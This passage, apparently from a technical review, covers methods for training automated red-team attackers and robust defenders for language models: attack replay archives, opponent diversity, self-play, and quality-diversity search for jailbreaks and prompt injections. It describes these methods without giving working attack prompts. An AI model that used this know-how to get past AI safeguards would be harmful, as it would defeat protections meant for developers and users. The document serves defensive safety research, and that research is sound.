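A new entry has one success, so its estimate starts at 2/3. If the defender then blocks it twice in the same round, the estimate falls to 2/5, and the system deletes the entry for being below 0.45. The system also shrinks all the tallies by 10% each round, so that old evidence counts for less as the defender changes. To choose which attacks to replay, it draws a random value from each attack's plausible range and picks the 32 attacks with the highest values. An attack with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes gets another try. The defender trains on the 32 replayed attacks and 64 fresh ones.

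Yu and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the success of old attacks:

Forgetting = average over old successful attacks of (success rate now − success rate then)

If a set of attacks succeeded 40% of the time at step 100 and 55% at step 300, forgetting is 15 points. A negative value means the defender has become better at stopping those attacks.

Their experiment measured only the first term. They replayed 4,000 attacks archived around each of three training steps against the final defender of the same run:

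| Attacks from | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |
| Step 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Step 300 | 8.1% | 12.8% |

The 24.5% success rate does not necessarily show forgetting as the paper defines it, because these attacks entered the archive by succeeding and may have had a higher success rate then. The trend with attack age is better evidence of forgetting. Without replay, older attacks worked better, as one would expect if the defender gradually lost its resistance to attacks it no longer trained on. With replay, an attack's age made almost no difference.

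Part of the benefit could be memorization, because the defender trained with replay had practiced on some of the same prompts. The WildJailbreak result suggests that memorization doesn't explain all of it, since those prompts came from outside the run. In another test, the defender with replay also answered more of the harmless requests, 94% compared with 90%, so it wasn't simply refusing more.

The WildJailbreak figures come from the same judge that supplied the training reward. The full system's success rate on WildJailbreak was 6.8% with that judge but 25.7% with each of two others. Yu and colleagues didn't rescore the version without replay, so the true size of the gap between the two versions is unknown. Each version in the replay comparison also comes from one run on one model, although three runs of the full system differed by only about a point on WildJailbreak.

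### What an archive costs

A hall of fame takes more computation every generation. With 20 candidates on one side and one stored opponent added per generation, playing every candidate once against every stored opponent takes 99,000 matches over 100 generations. Sampling ten stored opponents per candidate cuts that to fewer than 20,000. PSRO has to fill in new table entries after every addition and train each new player to a good reply, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes the extra simulations as computationally intensive. For FORK, a full table of five attackers and five guards takes up to 8,125 attempts, even with only 65 training goals. DACE needs much less computation because its replayed prompts add about 25% to the number of responses the models generate in each round, and it doesn't have to run the old attackers.

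Stored prompts also challenge a defender less than stored attackers do, because the defender can learn to recognize a fixed prompt, while an old attacker can still write new attacks for new situations. Replaying stored prompts is therefore better for preserving resistance to known attacks than for testing whether that resistance is general.

Drawing old opponents at random, as ARLAS does, adds no matches, but each opponent's share of training shrinks as the pool grows. By iteration 15, the newest attacker accounts for about 137 of the agent's 2,048 training episodes. If most older attackers rarely succeed by then, the agent mostly practices against attacks it can already resist. AlphaStar's weighting and FORK's solved mix both reduce this waste.

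Another option is to delete opponents that no longer add anything. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe an archive called LAPCA that stores only players that no other player dominates. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In the three-by-three example, no attacker dominates another, so all three would stay.

Deleting an attack because the defender now blocks it is risky, since that attack could later reveal that the defender has forgotten how to block it. DACE deletes such attacks and relies on its attacker to find similar ones again. Hard-opponent weighting has a milder version of this problem, because an opponent that always loses gets no more matches and its record never changes. A red-teaming run can avoid both problems by spending most of its matches on difficult old opponents, giving a small fixed share to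 all the others, and retesting anything it has retired before the final defender is released.

No weighting of the archived attacks can make up for an attack that the run never found. Suppose the archive contains A and C but not B. Against an equal mix of A and C, defender Y loses 30% of its matches, Z loses 50%, and X loses 70%. Selection would therefore choose Y, even though B beats Y 90% of the time.

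## Does a more varied set of opponents prevent overfitting?

Varied opponents probably reduce overfitting, but only if they have different weaknesses. No published red-teaming experiment appears to have measured the effect of variety while holding the amount of training constant. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that an attacker trained against one fixed defender tends to settle on one kind of attack.

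### What can vary

| What varies | Overfitting it might prevent |
|---|---|
| Wording | A defender learns to spot particular phrases |
| Strategy | A defender stops only familiar attack methods |
| Model family | An attacker exploits the quirks of one developer's models |
| Task or objective | A player does well in one setting, such as email, and badly in others |

Varied wording can't replace varied attack methods. CHASE hardened one model on a single attack method using many differently worded prompts, but the model improved little against other methods.

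Many copies of one model add little for a similar reason. If the results of any two opponents have correlation r, an average over n opponents is only as reliable as an average over this many independent ones:

Equivalent number of opponents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine defenders with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent defenders, while nine with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.5. By this rough measure, PRPO's four peers were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, or 1.1 without replacement and the diversity term.

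### When a diversity score misleads

Developers often measure variety by word overlap or by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that attacks can differ widely on these measures even when they use the same strategy and cause the same harm.

Two reasonable measures of variety can move in opposite directions. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reanalyzed a run in which the mix of attack families became more even, from the equivalent of 2.5 equally common families to 3.6. But attacks of the same family became more similar on average, with the embedding distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

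The variety that matters for overfitting is in which opponents each player beats. Suppose attacker P beats three defenders 80%, 70% and 10% of the time, and attacker Q beats them 70%, 80% and 10% of the time. P and Q may share no vocabulary, but a defender that trains against both faces nearly the same test twice. An attacker that beats the same three defenders 10%, 20% and 80% of the time would add much more variety.

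### One defender, fixed or changing

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, made an early case for using populations. In an experiment they cited, 54.7% of the attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed defender shared one theme, and 23.1% shared another. Their Red Teaming Game treats a whole conversation as a game between two sides. Its solver builds a population on each side, much as PSRO does, and adds a diversity measure to discourage the attackers from converging.

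Ma and colleagues also report that their game has the spinning-top shape, and they take this as confirmation that a population is necessary. That inference is a stretch, because attackers and defenders don't choose from the same strategies. A wide middle in that shape would also be a reason to keep opponents with different styles, which a population of near-copies doesn't provide.

Tava tested whether a single defender that keeps changing is enough to preserve variety in the attacks. In one run the defender stayed frozen. In two others it trained after every second attacker update, and in one of those the attacker's learning rate was halved. The table shows the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same request, as a share of its starting value.

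| Attacker updates | Frozen defender | Changing defender | Changing defender, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The changing defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Stopping the experiment after 12 updates would have led to a much more favorable conclusion. By the end, at least 80% of the attacks in both full-speed runs began with the same four words. The slower attacker's attacks stayed more varied, but fewer succeeded (53%, compared with 84% for the full-speed attacker with a changing defender).

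Tava traces the narrowing to a reward that counted only success. Between the 2nd and 12th updates, attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than other attacks. This advantage was about as large just after a defender update as at other times, so training kept favoring attacks similar to those that had already worked. Each defender update lasted only about 12 training steps, and a defender that learned faster might have changed the incentive more.

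Each condition had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large early on. The two full-speed runs already differed by 0.16 after two attacker updates, before either defender had changed. The gap of 0.40 after 12 updates is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is unreliable.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses early stopping. Its developers keep the defender checkpoint from the point where the attacker's reward levels off, because they expect further training to fit the defender to a narrow set of strategies.

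### GPT-Red and many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, with its one attacker and many learning defenders, uses reinforcement learning, so no Elo rating decides which models survive. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result that the defender will read.
2. The attacker tries drafts on that defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final attack.
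3. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender meets the attack while doing its task. The attacker earns a reward for causing the intended failure, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Both models train on the result.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that were robust to different attacks created an incentive to search for each defender's particular weakness.

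An attacker's incentive to learn several attacks depends on how the defenders' weaknesses differ. If one attack beats all nine defenders in a pool, the attacker has no more reason to learn another than if it faced a single defender. If each attack beats only three of the nine, repeating one attack wins a third of the matches, while choosing the right attack for each defender could win them all.

Wallace and colleagues checked this with nine frozen defenders by trying the attacks that succeeded against each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, so the attacker had found different weaknesses in different defenders. It had learned a general way to find weaknesses by probing, though each attack was still specialized.

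The more controlled experiments trained an attacker with one smaller GPT-5-series defender, so they tested adaptation rather than variety. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, even when the frozen attacker could revise its attacks by querying the defender. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, which suggests little forgetting. Attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against held-out ones. This is the clearest report of an attacker overfitting to its opponent in red-teaming, but Wallace and colleagues published no figures for it or for the collapse in the single-defender runs.

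GPT-Red's attacks also worked on versions of GPT that it hadn't trained against. They succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, but those models were presumably easier to attack, so the higher rate doesn't measure how well GPT-Red generalizes. A harder test used a vending-machine agent built by another company, Andon Labs. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real system.

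OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but a different attacker could find gaps that GPT-Red misses. After OpenAI corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition.

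These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the variety of defenders contributed, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways. The defenders OpenAI names are also all its own models, so it's unclear whether adding another developer's models would have helped more.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam is at the opposite extreme, because its attacker and defender are the same model with different instructions. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. Each reasons privately before writing. A guard model then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender loses points for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker loses points if its rewrite makes a harmless request harmful or a harmful one harmless.

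*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* compares a model trained through self-play with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The self-play model produced fairly varied attacks, even though its only opponent was itself. No tactic appeared in more than 30% of its attacks, while the other attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. The mix was equivalent to 4.6 equally common tactics in self-play and 1.9 with the fixed defender. Self-play without private reasoning had the lowest diversity of all, so an adapting opponent wasn't the only cause of the variety.

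The defenders improved too. WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 74% of the time before training and 37% after, compared with 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks. Across three Qwen models and three attack methods that adapt to the defender, success rates fell by an average of 31% relative to the original models. The smallest drop was from 88% to 80%, so a persistent method could still beat the defenders easily.

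The system's developers also prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium. A refusal scores zero, so a defender at equilibrium must average at least zero, or it would do better by always refusing. If any prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below zero, so the two sides could not have been at equilibrium.

### Can a model end up agreeing with itself?

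*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) makes two objections to this approach. One is that a defender that refuses everything can also satisfy the theorem if the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer would score above zero.

That weakens the theorem more than the training method, which penalizes needless refusals. The two groups disagree about how well the penalty works. The Self-RedTeam paper reports that compliance with safe requests that resemble unsafe ones rose by one or two percentage points for all three Qwen models, while La Malfa and colleagues measured falls of about two to three points. Neither group's models came close to refusing every request.

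Their other objection is that the attacker and defender share weights. When the defender resists an attack, training makes its safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely, so improving one role can damage the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then settles into being consistent with itself and stops searching for attacks that would really test it.

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play instead gives each role its own LoRA adapter on a frozen base model. Its attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's, succeeding on 35 of 100 harmful requests against the original 3B model, compared with 18, and on 24 against the 7B model, compared with 9.

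The evidence for better defenders is mixed. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak.

| Model size | Original model | One shared model | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

On DAN, another set of jailbreak prompts, the separate adapters did better at all three sizes, although their lead shrank from 28 points at 3B to two at 14B. Self-RedTeam's 14B model did much worse on WildJailbreak here (66%) than in its developers' own tests (37%), so differences in testing may matter as much as the choice of method.

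La Malfa and colleagues also played each method's attacker against the other's defender. The separate attackers won 17% of games at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers won 6% at both sizes. The researchers conclude that the shared model is a more permissive defender. But the separate attackers were already two to three times as successful against the original models, which could explain most of the difference.

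The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights between roles, because Self-RedTeam trains all the model's weights and the alternative trains only small adapters. Training a single shared adapter for both roles would have separated the two effects. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) directly measures the conflict between the two roles' updates to shared weights. The measured value had the predicted sign on harmful prompts but was only about one standard error from zero, which is too weak to establish a conflict.

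The critique is therefore a good reason to separate the roles in small models, where sharing may weaken the attacker, but it doesn't show that self-play usually collapses. Separate adapters also don't guarantee varied opponents, since both roles still depend on the same frozen model and may have the same blind spots.

### Grids of different attacks

Quality-diversity methods keep the best candidate of each kind, even if it is worse than candidates of other kinds. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the possibilities into a grid. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how Rainbow Teaming applies it to attack prompts, with risk category on one axis and attack style on the other. The system takes a stored prompt, rewrites it for a chosen cell, and tries it on the target model. If a judge finds that the new prompt produces a less safe answer than the cell's current prompt,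 the new prompt replaces the current one.

A prompt therefore competes only with others in its cell. If the best prompt in one cell succeeds 90% of the time and the best in another succeeds 30% of the time, both stay. Selection on success alone would tend to fill the population with variants of the stronger prompt.

The axes determine what kind of variety the grid preserves. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a version that evolves strategies instead of prompt text. Its search space is smaller, but each stored attack has a readable label, so developers can group failures by cause.

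Wang, Xue and colleagues use a grid to train several attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. With 14 risk categories and 11 styles, there are 154 cells. An attack earns this reward:

Reward = probability of the requested category × probability of the requested style × harmfulness of the answer

An attack with values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 earns their product, 0.36, so an attacker gains little from a harmful answer of the wrong kind. The system periodically reassigns styles according to what each attacker produces most. Wang, Xue and colleagues report that the system filled 27.6% more of the grid than earlier methods and raised the total harmfulness score across the grid by 26.0%.

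These scores measure how many kinds of attack the system found, not whether a defender trained on them would resist unfamiliar ones. Attacks in different cells may also exploit the same weakness, because prompts that work for one risk category often work for another after small changes.

### Species and several criteria

Another way to preserve variety is to group similar candidates into species and choose parents from within each species. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared two similarity measures and two grouping methods. The similarity measures were embedding distance and a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. The grouping methods were leader-based, which compares each prompt with the best member of a species, and density-based, which links neighboring prompts into chains.

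Each method had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations and started from the same 50 prompts. Fitness is a moderation model's score, from 0 to 1, for the target's answer, reduced if the target refused.

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Density | 0.80 | 2 |
| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 |
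| Implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| None | No species | 0.60 | – |

The differences between the two grouping methods could be due to chance. The 95% interval for density's advantage runs from −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.315 with implication. The top prompts became less varied over time under every method, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this decline.

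The number of species was a poor predictor of both fitness and variety. Density grouping with the implication measure put nearly all grouped prompts into one species but tied for the highest fitness. In an earlier test on stored prompts, about 81% of the prompts this method grouped were off-topic for their species, compared with 2% for density grouping with embeddings. This can happen because density grouping links prompts in chains. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three join one species even if A and C have little in common.

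Embeddings with density grouping kept a better spread than the implication measure. Shelar and Desell found that the embeddings produced 21 species with a best fitness of at least 0.9, covering 20 topics. When they used the implication measure, many of the best prompts were variants of a few starting prompts. Anyone running red-teaming with a varied archive would therefore want to know which topics and weaknesses its species cover, as well as how many species it has.

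Selecting on several criteria is another way to preserve variety. Raj and Deb propose judging attackers by how often they succeed and how hard they are to detect, and defenders by the attacks they block and the harmless requests they refuse. The algorithm favors candidates that no other candidate beats on every criterion, rather than combining the criteria into one score. Suppose one attacker succeeds 60% of the time and evades detection 20% of the time, while another succeeds 40% of the time and evades detection 50% of the time. Both would stay. An attacker that succeeds 35% of the time and evades detection 40% of the time would probably be dropped, because the second attacker is better on both criteria.

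The scheme remains a proposal without a red-teaming experiment, and it costs one match per attacker-defender pair in each generation.

The criteria may also preserve the wrong kind of variety. Two defenders can make different trade-offs between safety and usefulness and still miss the same attack. Raj and Deb combine each candidate's results across all its opponents, so a specialist that handles one rare opponent could be eliminated. Treating each opponent, or each group of similar opponents, as a separate criterion would protect specialists better. With many criteria, however, few candidates would be clearly worse than another.

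### Variety or simply more training?

More opponents often mean more training, so a varied pool may produce better results because of the extra training rather than the variety. Wallace and colleagues don't report whether their single-defender and many-defender runs used the same amount of compute. The final GPT-Red run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, which makes it especially hard to attribute its results to any one factor.

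Self-RedTeam's basic version trained on 50% more examples than defender-only training and took 44% to 48% longer. When both methods also trained on ordinary conversations, they took almost the same time on Llama-3.1-8B, at 3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for defender-only training. The 37% and 51% success rates for Qwen2.5-14B come from these versions with ordinary conversations, so extra training time probably doesn't explain that gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attack variety, because self-play uses an attacker that adapts and defender-only training uses a fixed dataset.

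Shelar and Desell held the number of evaluations equal, but their target model never changed and no defender trained on the results. PRPO's comparisons also used equal numbers of attacks, but none isolated the effect of its diversity term.

For now, the main evidence for varied opponents is that attackers trained against one defender collapse and defenses trained on one method transfer poorly. This supports including a few opponents that fail in different ways, but not adding many similar ones. When the total number of matches is fixed, adding opponents also leaves fewer matches against each. An attacker with 9,000 matches can play nine defenders only 1,000 times each, and it may not learn to beat any of them as thoroughly as it would if it played a single defender 9,000 times.
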